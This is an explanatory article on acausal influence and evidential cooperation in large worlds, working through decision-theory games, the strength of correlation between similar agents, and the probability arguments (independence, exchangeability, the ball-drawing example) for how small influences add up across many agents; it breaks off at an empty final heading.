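# Acausal influence over many agents: how small probabilities add up to a large expected effect

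## Influence without causation, and why the number of agents matters

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, acausal influence is the degree to which your choice is evidence about the choice of an agent you cannot causally affect. Two people who reason alike will tend to decide alike, even if they live too far apart to ever exchange a signal, so each person's choice is evidence about the other's. Some theories of rational choice treat this evidence as a reason to act one way rather than another, while others disregard it. Your choice is usually only weak evidence about any single distant agent. But the universe may hold an enormous number of agents who reason somewhat as you do, and a small influence on each of them can add up to a large expected effect.

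### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The usual starting case is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the version in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024), your opponent is an exact copy of you. Each of you presses one of two buttons. Defecting adds $1 to your own payoff, and cooperating adds $2 to the other player's. Neither of you sees the other's choice before choosing, you will never meet afterwards, and you each care only about your own money. If both cooperate, each gets $2; if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

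Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose an act based on what it would cause, ignoring what it is merely evidence for. Your act has no effect on the copy, so a follower of CDT holds the copy's choice fixed and compares the buttons. Defecting yields $3 instead of $2 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the copy defects. You get a dollar more by defecting in either case, so under CDT you should defect.

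According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on your choosing it. An exact copy of you in identical circumstances will press whichever button you press. You should therefore expect $2 if you cooperate and only $1 if you defect, so EDT recommends cooperating. Leslie (1991) described the same relation with a double in another half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it isn't true causation, but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

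Many philosophers disagree, mainly for the reason Lewis (1979) gave in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He considered two prisoners who may each take a thousand dollars or decline it, where declining gives the other prisoner a million. He held that taking the thousand is rational however alike the two are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. Your choice doesn't affect whether the other prisoner declines, so it doesn't affect whether you get the million, and either way you are a thousand dollars better off if you take the thousand. On this view, a person who cooperates with her copy gives up money for good news about something she did nothing to bring about. Lewis did not deny that people who decline the thousand will probably get the million, which defenders of EDT count in their favour, but he thought this was irrelevant to whether declining is rational.

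A second complaint is that EDT appears to give bad advice in medical cases. Suppose a bodily condition causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer, but quitting would not prevent it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a Q&A accompanying Chi and Aldred's explainer, gives the standard reply that the smoker's desire to smoke is already evidence of the condition, and the act of smoking adds no more.

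Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one holding a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million only if a predictor foresaw that she would leave the thousand. CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking only the opaque one if the predictor is reliable enough. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one. For the 48 decision theorists in the sample, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. The argument about large numbers of agents therefore starts from a minority position, at least among specialists. However, it does not depend on EDT alone, since several newer theories also recommend cooperating with a copy, and someone unsure which theory is right might still give the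 argument some weight.

### How the influence fades

Exact copies are a philosopher's device, and the argument needs a measure that applies to less perfect resemblance. Let c stand for the strength of your acausal influence on another agent:

c = P(the other cooperates, given that you cooperate) − P(the other cooperates, given that you do not)

For an exact copy, c is 1 − 0 = 1, and for an agent whose decision is unrelated to yours, it is 0. If you would think a stranger 60% likely to cooperate on learning that you cooperate, and 55% likely on learning that you don't, c is 0.05. In the two-button game, EDT favours cooperating when 2c is greater than 1, so c must be above 0.5.

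Chi and Aldred describe a series of agents with progressively lower c. The first, just below an exact copy, is a near-copy who has been given shoes of a different colour. Next come a copy made a day ago and one made a year ago, each with its own surroundings since, then an identical twin with a slightly different upbringing, a randomly chosen human, and a randomly chosen intelligent being of any kind. The colour of the shoes hardly matters to the decision, so c stays close to 1 for the near-copy, whereas a randomly chosen intelligent being also differs in how it reasons. It is hard to say how fast c falls between these two cases. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) is the paper that most of this discussion goes back to. In it, Oesterheld suspects that no simple principle determines how the decisions of different agents are correlated.

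The value of c also depends on what you know and why you act, so it can differ between decisions even for the same two agents. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learned to predict the players in such games almost perfectly. As you hand in your card marked "cooperate", he tells you that 18 of the 19 others will defect. If you believe him, your choice gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, and c drops to about zero although the players are as similar as before. Similarly, if you cooperate because you accept this kind of argument, your cooperation is no evidence about what people who reject the argument will do.

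EDT and CDT can disagree even when c is small. Lewis calculated that, with a thousand dollars at stake against a million, they disagree once you expect the other prisoner to match your choice with an average reliability above 0.5005. That corresponds to a c above 0.001, because c equals twice the average reliability minus one. The weak influence matters in this case because the million is so much larger than the thousand, but a weak influence can also matter because there are many agents.

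### From twenty players to a million

Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for cooperation based on similar reasoning, ran a game of this sort with twenty friends and colleagues for a 1983 article. He had hoped that everyone would cooperate, but fourteen defected. In Oesterheld's version, twenty players receive the same letter, saying that the organiser chose them because they think alike about odd problems such as this one. Cooperating adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

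The calculation below uses Oesterheld's payoffs to find how alike the players must be before EDT favours cooperating. Let a be the probability that any given other player cooperates if you do, and b the probability that she cooperates if you defect.

- Expected payoff from cooperating: 19 × $2 × a = $38a
- Expected payoff from defecting: $5 + $38b

Cooperating is better when 38a > 5 + 38b, or a − b > 5/38. Since a − b is c, the threshold for c is about 0.13. An influence of 13 percentage points on each player is much less than a copy would provide, but it is a lot to expect from strangers.

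This threshold is more useful when stated as a number of additional cooperators. Cooperating costs you $5 and each additional cooperator is worth $2 to you, so your choice has to be evidence of more than 2.5 additional cooperators. This number is the same for any group size, so with n other players, c need only exceed 2.5/n, which shrinks as the group grows.

| Number of other players | c above which EDT favours cooperating (own calculation) |
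|---|---|
| 1 | no value is enough, since c cannot exceed 1 |
| 19 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 |

With a million others, one chance in 400,000 per player suffices. Against a single opponent with these payoffs, even an exact copy would not.

This arithmetic assumes that a cooperator gives $2 to every other player, however many there are, rather than dividing a fixed sum among them. That assumption is more plausible if the players care about how things go everywhere, because one improvement can then please any number of them at once. The derivation doesn't require the other players to choose independently of one another, since expected values add up in the same way however correlated their choices are.

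### Where so many similar agents might be

Oesterheld doubts that this reasoning matters much between people on Earth. They usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, they can reward and punish each other in repeated interactions, and there are relatively few of them. He turns to cosmology to find larger numbers of agents.

Space may be infinite, and if so, we would expect infinitely many civilizations. According to eternal inflation, our universe is one bubble among a great many. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, some of which contain agents very like us. Chi and Aldred list all three possibilities and note that any one would be enough.

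None of them is settled physics. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accept many-worlds. If the universe is finite and has no other branches or bubbles, the number of other civilizations depends on how often intelligent life arises, and estimates of that vary widely. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* lists similar reasons to expect other civilizations, but cautions that the size of the observable universe arguably does not even make them likely. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives other civilizations only a 50% chance of existing should still focus more on the case where they exist, because her decisions matter more there. He concedes that this fails for some values. For example, a person who cares about average welfare has more influence if the universe is small.

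If the world is large, EDT and similar theories lead to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced as multiverse-wide superrationality. ECL is the proposal to benefit the values of distant similar agents because doing so is evidence that they benefit yours. In Oesterheld's example, a person cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, a gain she values at 1, or help build a flourishing society worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has few ways left to make her world more interesting, but could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little. If the two reason alike, the first agent's choice to help is evidence that the second also helps.

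The agents you help need not be the ones who help you. Chi and Aldred imagine three agents in a ring. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. B has no way to repay A. But if all three see their choice as one between keeping and giving, and decide in the same way, A's giving is evidence that C gives too, and A ends up with $7 instead of $1. Actual agents in very different situations may not see their choices so uniformly. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide humans at all, and suggests that an agent's decisions may correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't.

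Oesterheld's own numbers show how little similarity ECL would need. Suppose that 99.99% of all agents are entirely unaffected by your choice, most of them because they have never considered the idea. Suppose that a billion agents remain, and that your cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. You should then expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate than if you do not. The billion would be one ten-thousandth of a population of ten trillion, so c averaged over everyone is only one in a million. Your cooperation also benefits any number of free riders among the unaffected, but this does not reduce the 10 million. (An infinite population would raise separate problems about how to add anything up.)

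The sum relies on most of the influences pointing the same way. Some agents might be less likely to cooperate given that you do, which would reduce the total. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare, because most people who learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise their estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. He also gives a mathematical reason, based on covariance, which measures how two agents' choices vary together. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average agent's covariances with all the others cannot add up to less than −1/4, however large the group, but they can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4 in a group of n. The lower limit applies only to the average agent, and you might be an unusual one, but you would need a special reason to think so.

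A 1% influence on each of a billion agents gives an expected 10 million more cooperators, but that average is compatible with very different situations. Your cooperating might almost certainly go with close to 10 million more agents cooperating. Or it might go with a 99% chance of no change anywhere and a 1% chance of a billion more cooperators.

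## Two meanings of "a small influence"

If your cooperating makes a distant agent 1% more likely to cooperate, this can mean two things, which Chi and Aldred distinguish in the Q&A that accompanies their explainer. With graded influence, your choice definitely influences what the agent does, but shifts its chance of cooperating by only one percentage point. With a chance of a link, your choice probably makes no difference to the agent, but there is a 1% chance that it determines what the agent does. An agent is linked to you if it would make the same choice as you, whatever you chose.

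Ordinary causal influence also comes in both forms. A café that moves its cakes next to the till makes every customer slightly more likely to buy one, which is graded influence. An unlabelled switch in an unfamiliar house is an example of a chance of a link. It probably doesn't control the porch light, but if it does, your setting of the switch determines whether the light is on.

### One agent at a time

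In a June 2023 essay, Jim Buhler calls two agents "decision-entangled" if one's decision is evidence of the other's. He assumes, "at least for the sake of simplicity", that on any given problem two agents either are entangled or are not. A weak acausal influence must then mean a low probability of being entangled. The appendix to an earlier post of his, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, gives the probabilities for this case.

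Let p be the probability that the other agent is linked to you, and q the probability that it cooperates if it is not linked. If you cooperate, the agent may cooperate either because it is linked to you or despite being unlinked. If you defect, it can cooperate only if it is unlinked.

- P(the other cooperates, given that you cooperate) = p + (1 − p)q
- P(the other cooperates, given that you defect) = (1 − p)q

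Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p, so c = p (own calculation). For example, if p is 0.05 and q is 0.6, the agent has a 62% chance of cooperating if you cooperate and a 57% chance if you defect. A second agent might have no links to anyone, but a chance of cooperating that changes with your choice between the same two values. EDT uses only probabilities conditional on your act, so it gives the same advice about both agents. Buhler draws this conclusion in a footnote to the appendix and sees no need to model partial entanglement separately.

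The result c = p assumes that your choice is not evidence about whether the agent is linked to you or about what unlinked agents do. If cooperating were evidence that you are a common type of reasoner, p would be higher given that you cooperate, and c would no longer simply equal p.

In some games you also need to know q. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. According to the appendix, you should cooperate if p is above 1/3, whatever q is. But if a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is (q + 1)/(q + 3), which rises from 1/3 when unlinked agents never cooperate to 1/2 when they always do. Defecting gains you 1 in the first game whatever the other player does, but in the second it gains you 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the two-button game and the game with twenty players, as in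 the first game, the gain from defecting doesn't depend on what others do, so you only need c to apply EDT.

### Many agents together

Suppose there are a thousand agents, with c = 0.01 for each. Under graded influence, your cooperating might raise every agent's chance of cooperating from 50% to 51%, which raises the expected number of cooperators from 500 to 510. If each agent decides independently once its chance is fixed, the standard deviation is about 16, so the ten additional cooperators would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With a million agents, the expected number rises from 500,000 to 510,000 and the standard deviation is only 500. The difference is then 20 standard deviations (own calculation), which would be easy to detect.

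If a small influence means a small chance of a link, the quantity of interest is K, the number of agents linked to you. Its expected value is n times p, which is again 10 for a thousand agents with a p of 0.01 each. The spread of K also depends on how the links are related. If they are independent, K will probably be close to 10. If they all depend on a single fact, K may be 1,000 with a probability of 1% and zero otherwise.

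When the links are independent, each agent cooperates independently of the rest, with a fixed probability given that you cooperate and a lower one given that you defect. Graded influence implies the same if the agents decide independently. So the two readings give different predictions about large groups only if they differ in how the agents depend on one another.

The choice of reading doesn't affect expected values. Oesterheld relies on this in an example calculation that assumes some number of agents are perfectly correlated with you. He thinks it more realistic that very many agents correlate with you weakly and very few perfectly, but says the implications are similar. He is right about the expected number of cooperators, since ten agents with c = 1 add as much to it as a thousand with c = 0.01.

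### How many agents did you influence?

EDT doesn't by itself determine how many agents your choice influenced. It gives the number of cooperators to expect if you cooperate and the number to expect if you defect, but it doesn't identify which agents would have acted differently had you chosen differently.

The agent in the earlier example has a 62% chance of cooperating if you cooperate and a 57% chance if you defect. Suppose it has one of four dispositions: it matches your choice, does the opposite, cooperates regardless, or defects regardless. Many combinations of probabilities for these dispositions would produce those two figures. The table shows the two extremes.

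| Disposition | Fewest agents match you (own calculation) | Most agents match you (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches your choice | 5% | 43% |
| Does the opposite | 0% | 38% |
| Cooperates regardless | 57% | 19% |
| Defects regardless | 38% | 0% |

Among a thousand such agents, the expected number who match you could be anywhere from 50 to 430. If it is 430, another 380 are expected to do the opposite, so you should expect 50 more cooperators either way. EDT uses only that difference. To know whether you probably influence many agents or probably none, you also need a model of what they would have done otherwise, which EDT does not provide. Buhler's formula corresponds to the middle column because it assumes that no agents do the opposite. Oesterheld's reasons for thinking such agents rare support that assumption, but it is not part of EDT.

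Graded influence is also a model of this kind, in which the agent has no settled disposition, only a chance that varies with your choice. Chi and Aldred describe influence this way, as weakening gradually from near-copies to strangers. In their toy model, your choice raises the probability that each of 990,000 agents with other values decides as you do by 0.001. The expected total is 990 agents, but it would be the same if each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being linked.

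Buhler sees the gradual decline differently. He thinks entangled agents must hold compatible decision theories, process information in similar enough ways, and have met compatible evidence, and that small things can prevent this. He thinks Alice after lunch is more likely to be entangled with Alice before lunch than with some distant stranger, but he doubts even the former. Whether she accepts an argument might depend on her mood or on who showed it to her. On this view, a version of you from yesterday is either linked to you or not, and a high c only means that you think it probably is. Buhler would start by assuming that a given agent is not entangled with him, and he concedes that how he would update from there is underdefined. He posted the essay later, with the warning that it may not reflect his current views.

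The disagreement is partly about what to count as already settled. Suppose another agent accepts the argument for cooperating exactly when you do, but acts on it only when it is in a generous mood, which is half the time. If you cooperate, it has a 50% chance of cooperating, and if you defect, it certainly defects, so c is 0.5. If you treat the mood as a matter of chance, your influence is graded. If you treat the mood as already fixed but unknown to you, the agent is equally likely to be linked to you or certain to defect. The case is the same under both descriptions. The second seems more natural for agents whose decisions follow strictly from their reasoning and circumstances, because only your uncertainty is then graded. But it doesn't imply that different agents' moods depend on one another, and whether they do determines how K is spread.

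### Finding out whom you influence

You may be able to reduce this uncertainty by investigating. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice's influence on Bob is 0.5, and that for 10 cents she can press a button to learn whether it is really 1 or 0. Both answers are equally likely, so their average is still 0.5. The button could, for example, tell her which of two algorithms Bob uses, when only one of them resembles hers. Alternatively, Alice might know everything about the algorithms but be confused about how to infer a correlation from them. The button would then tell her what she would conclude after more thought, although Finnveden warns that this kind of uncertainty is much harder to treat with ordinary probabilities.

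The same holds for groups. Suppose you have an influence of 0.05 on each of a thousand agents, or 50 in total. You learn that a tenth of them use a method of reasoning close to yours, which raises c to 0.41 for those 100 agents and lowers it to 0.01 for the other 900. The total is 41 + 9, which is still 50. If you don't know how many agents are similar, the total may change when you find out. It would be 70 with 150 similar agents and 30 with only 50 (own calculation). But before you find out, the total you should expect is still 50.

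This rule has a condition. Let e be the possible result of an investigation. If e is equally likely whether you cooperate or defect, the law of total probability gives

c = P(e) × (c given e) + P(not e) × (c given not e)

Finnveden ensures this condition holds with his "no prediction" assumption, which excludes observations that correlate with the choices in question. Other evidence can still turn a weak influence on everyone into a strong influence on a few. If you kept investigating, you might end up with a c of 1 for 50 agents and 0 for the other 950. Your original 0.05 would then have been the probability of a link with each agent. If no evidence could ever distinguish the agents further, there would be more reason to regard the influence as graded.

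It can also be worth paying to find out how large the influence is. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so paying makes sense only if c is above 1/3. Each can press a button that shows whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two results are equally likely, c is 0.3 before pressing, and an unconditional payment has an expected value of −$0.10. Pressing the button and paying only if it shows 0.5 has an expected value of $0.25, minus the cost of the button (own calculation).

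Influence can also run in only one direction. In Finnveden's example, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob on Carol, and Carol on Alice, but not the other way round. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, who can influence her, because this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, who can influence him. Doing so has an expected value of $0.50. The agents can also spend 10 cents to find out whether a given influence is really 1 or 0. Alice does better to check whether Carol influences her and pay only if so, which is worth $0.90. If Bob does the same, he checks whether Alice influences him, so he pays in exactly the cases where her choice influences his. Checking her own influence on Bob is worth only $0.15, even though that influence is her only reason for paying, because if she makes her payment depend on the answer, Bob probably makes his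 depend on his influence over Carol. Finnveden calls the result "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling.

### Learning what the others chose

The "no prediction" assumption rules out information like the prediction from Oesterheld's postal worker, which is about what the other players will do, not how similar they are to you. If he is right that all but one of them will defect, you get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. Defecting would also pay better if he had told you they would all cooperate. Every player hears a prediction like this, and if they all reason this way, they all defect and end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

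The averaging rule fails here because the news depends on your choice. Suppose the only other player is an exact copy of you. A correct report that she cooperates is certain if you cooperate and impossible if you defect. Your influence of 1 is therefore entirely influence over which report you will hear, and once you have heard it, you have none left. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

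His remedy is to commit to cooperating before the postal worker speaks, whatever the news turns out to be. Your commitment is then still evidence that similar players commit too, so you can expect better news. He also favours updatelessness, the general policy of acting as you would have committed to act before you learned what you now know. The drawback is that if the news is bad anyway, you have to cooperate even though you know it will lose you $5.

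A sufficiently good theory of how civilizations behave could have a similar effect for agents beyond causal reach, whom no postal worker can report on. If you were already sure that between 3.0% and 3.1% of civilizations cooperate, your choice could not shift the expected share by more than 0.1 percentage points, however many of them resembled you.

### Whose probabilities?

Every value of c so far is a degree of belief. Oesterheld points out that correlations between decisions make sense only under this interpretation of probability. If two similar agents repeatedly made the same decision, a record of their decisions would show no correlation, because neither agent's decision ever varied. Yet someone who saw one of them cooperate would have good reason to expect the other to cooperate too. Counting past decisions therefore cannot replace a judgment about how alike the agents are.

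Oesterheld is inclined to think that this judgment has a right answer. In his view, the correlations would follow from a full solution to decision theory and to the problem of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. He allows that such a solution probably depends on the beliefs one starts with.

There is reason to be less confident than he is, because we can test a conditional prediction only if its condition comes true. If you cooperate, you may find out what the others did, but you can't test your prediction of what they would do given that you defect, and c is the difference between the two predictions. Two people might therefore do equally well on every prediction they can check and still disagree about c. If the other agents are beyond causal reach, they can't check either prediction. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, but that Alice puts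 c at 0.2 and Bob puts it at 0.5. Alice keeps her dollar, because she needs c to be above 1/3. If both had paid, each would have been $2 better off than if neither had, but later events may never convince Alice that her estimate was too low. Perhaps good reasoners tend to arrive at similar estimates anyway, since the habits of thought that work well for checkable questions probably shape their views on the rest. This is a further assumption, though, and the case for ECL is weaker without it.

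An agreed measure of similarity would leave less room for disagreement. In the 2025 post *Logical Correlation*, the pseudonymous writer niplav notes that there is no established way to estimate how strongly two decision algorithms correlate, and tries to construct one. Matching outputs are not enough, because a program might give the same answers as you for completely different reasons, so that a slight change in the input would make it behave quite differently. *Logical Correlation* aims for a measure that forms a spectrum, which is closer to Chi and Aldred's view of influence than to Buhler's.

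The first proposal compares two programs step by step, working backwards from their outputs. With D for the distance between two strings of symbols, the score is

D(outputs) + 1 − exp(−S)

where S adds up the distances between the programs' intermediate states, usually with less weight on earlier ones. A lower score means that the programs are more alike. The formula has an awkward flaw, which niplav admits: a program that performs the same computation in mirror image comes out as extremely dissimilar. A second proposal compares how much each part of the programs' memory contributes to the result. It copes better with mirror images, but it still gives a poor score to two programs that do the same work in a different order. One reader asked why the measure should behave like a distance at all, given that statistical correlations can be negative.

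Even a measure without these flaws would not yield c directly. It takes two fully specified programs as input, and you know almost nothing about how a distant agent works. You would also need a rule for turning similarity into a difference between two conditional probabilities. And because the measure would compare only two programs at a time, you could not tell from a thousand scores, each showing a slight similarity to you, whether the links are independent or all depend on one fact.

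## The ball-drawing argument

If the links are independent, a small chance of a link to each of very many agents can make it almost certain that many of them are linked to you. Oesterheld argues this in a footnote, where he wants to distinguish ECL from Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an expected-value calculation. He imagines drawing balls from a box:

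1. The box holds 1,000,000 balls.
2. Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding a blue ball.
3. The draws are independent of one another.
4. Therefore, the box almost certainly holds quite a few blue balls.

In their Q&A, *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, Chi and Aldred apply this argument to links between agents. Each ball represents another agent and is blue if that agent is linked to you. The number of balls is n, the chance of drawing blue is p, and the number of blue balls is K. Any given agent is very unlikely to be linked to you, but you can be almost certain that many are. You need the argument only if weak influence means a small chance of a link, because under graded influence you already influence every agent.

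### How close K is to its expected value

Suppose you empty the box and all million draws are independent. The expected number of blue balls is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or 1,000. The standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or about 32, so the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The probability of finding no blue balls is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about e^(−1,000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit (own calculation).

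K is this predictable because of the law of large numbers. The more independent trials you run, the more likely the share of successes is to be close to the probability of success in each trial. K tends to stray further from its expected value as n grows, but the expected value grows faster. With a hundred times as many agents, the expected value is a hundred times larger, but the standard deviation is only about ten times larger. The table shows the figures for p = 1/1,000.

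| Number of other agents (n) | Expected number linked | Standard deviation (own calculation) | Probability that none is linked (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.0045% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | less than 10^(−43) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | less than 10^(−434) |

If the links are independent, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that K is half its expected value or less to at most e^(−np/8). For a million agents, this is e^(−125), or less than one in 10^54 (own calculation). If some agents resemble you more than others and so are more likely to be linked to you, the bound still holds with the sum of their individual chances in place of np.

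Because the bound depends on np, the argument needs the further premise that n is much larger than 1/p, which a large population doesn't guarantee. With a billion agents and a p of one in a trillion, the expected number linked to you is 0.001, so there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is, even if the links are independent (own calculation). Oesterheld's example of a billion agents with an influence of 1% on each easily satisfies the premise. If the 1% is the chance of a link, the expected number linked is 10 million, with a standard deviation of about 3,100 (own calculation). But someone who thinks, like Buhler, that small differences can prevent a link might assign a much lower p.

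### Expected numbers and near-certainty

The argument combines two results. The expected number linked is np, and the actual number is almost certainly close to np. Only the second result requires independence or something close to it, because expected values add up even when the links are dependent.

Suppose that two agents each have a 10% chance of being linked to you. The expected number linked is 0.2 in all of the following cases (own calculation):

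- The links are independent. There is an 18% chance that exactly one agent is linked and a 1% chance that both are, and 0.18 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.2.
- A single fact determines both links. There is a 10% chance that both agents are linked, and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.
- The links exclude each other. There is a 20% chance that exactly one agent is linked, which again gives 0.2.

Dependence changes how often the links occur together, but the expected total depends only on how often each of them occurs.

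If you maximise expected value and each additional cooperator is worth the same to you, you need to know only the expected number of additional cooperators. In the game with twenty players, cooperating costs you $5 and each additional cooperator is worth $2 to you. With the same payoffs but a million other players, if p is 1/1,000 and the links are independent, you gain about $1,995 by cooperating, with a standard deviation of $63. If instead there is a 90% chance that nobody is linked to you and a 10% chance that 10,000 players are, you will probably lose $5 by cooperating, but you have a 10% chance of gaining $19,995. The expected gain is $1,995 in both cases (own calculation), so EDT favours cooperating equally strongly.

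Oesterheld's figure of 10 million additional cooperators is also an expected value, and it would hold even if the argument about the box failed. Near-certainty matters to people who are risk-averse or who disregard very small probabilities. It can also matter if the benefit depends on the total passing some threshold.

### What independent draws presuppose

Independence is a stronger assumption than the example suggests. Suppose you return each ball to the box and mix the balls before drawing again. If you know that exactly 1,000 of the balls are blue, each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding blue, whatever you drew before. The draws are independent in this case because you already know how many balls are blue.

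If you don't know what is in the box, you learn something about its contents from each draw, which changes the probability of blue on the next one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the box holds no blue balls and a 10% chance that it holds 10,000. The chance that your first draw is blue is then 10% × 1%, or 1 in 1,000. If it is blue, you know that the box holds 10,000 blue balls, so the chance of blue on the next draw rises to 1 in 100 (own calculation). Before you see any results, every draw has the probability that Oesterheld specifies, even though the box probably contains no blue balls.

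If you keep the balls you draw, the draws are not independent even when you know the box's composition, because each ball you remove changes what is left, as the lecture notes *Lecture 25* explain. The effect is tiny here, since after one blue ball the chance of another falls only from 1,000 in 1,000,000 to 999 in 999,999. The draws would be exactly independent, even as you emptied the box, if a machine had coloured each ball separately with a known 1 in 1,000 chance of making it blue. The standard deviation of 32 applies to this version. You don't know exactly how many balls the machine coloured blue, but you know its setting. If you didn't, each ball would be evidence about the setting and so about the other balls.

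The draws are therefore independent only if you know either the proportion of blue balls or the chance that produced it. For agents, this means knowing how common it is for them to be linked to you and being unsure only which ones are, which already assumes much of the conclusion.

A weaker assumption, exchangeability, goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). Draws are exchangeable for you if your probability for a series of results doesn't depend on their order, so that you think blue, white, white is as likely as white, white, blue. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, sets out de Finetti's theorem about such beliefs. If you regard an endless series of yes-or-no results as exchangeable, your beliefs are the same as if each result were the toss of a coin whose bias you don't know. The tosses would be independent if you knew the bias. Since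 you don't, you average over the possible biases, and each toss is evidence about the rest.

Exchangeability suits cases where you hope to learn from past observations. In 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad analysed draws from an urn of unknown composition as a simple model of reasoning from observed ravens to unobserved ones (Zabell 1989). If you thought the ravens' colours were independent and already knew the chance that each was black, seeing any number of black ravens would not change your expectations about the next one.

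You can't sample distant agents this way, because you will never observe whether one of them is linked to you. But you can ask whether learning of one link would make you expect others. If it would, you don't regard the links as independent. This is likely if your value for p reflects ignorance about how common your way of reasoning is.

You can still use the law of large numbers, but only separately for each possible proportion of linked agents. A reader commenting on Chi and Aldred's Q&A recommends a similar approach to the effects of correlated agents' actions. These effects may have common factors, for instance because similar agents tend to be biased in the same direction. The reader would estimate the total for each possible value of such factors and then combine the estimates. For the box with either no blue balls or 10,000, the combined estimate is 1,000, which is far from both possible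 numbers.

Exchangeability is a substantive assumption. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a strictly alternating series of heads and tails is better evidence about the next toss than a jumbled series with the same number of heads. Treating the tosses as exchangeable would mean ignoring this difference. Such patterns matter less for distant agents, because they come in no obvious order, but there are different kinds of agents. Learning that one near-copy was linked to you would tell you more about other near-copies than about randomly chosen intelligent beings. So it is reasonable to treat agents as exchangeable only if you know of no relevant difference between them.

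### Independent decisions and independent links

For the independence premise, Oesterheld requires the other agents' decisions about cooperating to be "mostly independent of one another", while Chi and Aldred require your acausal influences over different agents to be "somewhat independent". If a weak influence means a small chance of a link, Chi and Aldred's condition is about the links. A link depends on what the agent would have done had you chosen differently, as well as on what it actually decides.

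Agents' decisions can depend heavily on one another even if their links to you are independent. Suppose each of a million agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked to you, and all the unlinked agents cooperate if a certain theorem is true and defect if it is false. Suppose also that your choice is no evidence about the theorem. Nearly all the agents will then make the same decision. But about 1,000 agents are linked to you whether or not the theorem is true, so about 1,000 more agents cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. Oesterheld's condition fails in this case, although his conclusion holds.

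His condition can't mean that the decisions are completely independent, either, because his argument against negative correlations treats one agent's cooperation as evidence that others cooperate. Moreover, if you regard yourself as a typical member of an exchangeable group, any two other agents' decisions are as good evidence about each other as your decision is about either of theirs, and the correlation between those two decisions equals c (own calculation).

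If c is small, this correlation is small too, and one might reasonably call the decisions "mostly independent". But this still doesn't determine how many agents are linked to you. Consider two populations of a million agents, in both of which each agent is as likely to cooperate as to defect:

- **A thousand ways of reasoning.** The population contains 1,000 equally common ways of reasoning. Agents who reason in the same way make the same choice, and agents who reason in different ways choose independently.
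- **One shared possibility.** There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the agents, including you, would make the same choice. Otherwise, they all choose independently.

In both populations, c is 0.001, and so is the correlation between any two agents' decisions (own calculation). In the population with a thousand ways of reasoning, you can be almost certain that about 1,000 agents are linked to you, while in the population with one shared possibility, there is a 99.9% chance that none are. If you knew only how strongly each pair of decisions was correlated, you could not tell which population you were in.

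Even if the others' decisions were completely independent of one another given your choice, this would support a slightly different conclusion. The number of cooperators would be predictable whichever choice you made. But as with graded influence, the expected numbers if you cooperate and if you defect may be too close to tell apart. With a million agents, a c of 0.001 and unlinked agents who cooperate half the time, the two expected numbers differ by only two standard deviations (own calculation).

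Chi and Aldred's condition is closer to what the box argument requires, because the blue balls represent links. But "somewhat independent" doesn't specify how much the links can depend on one another before K becomes unpredictable.

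## When the links to other agents stand or fall together

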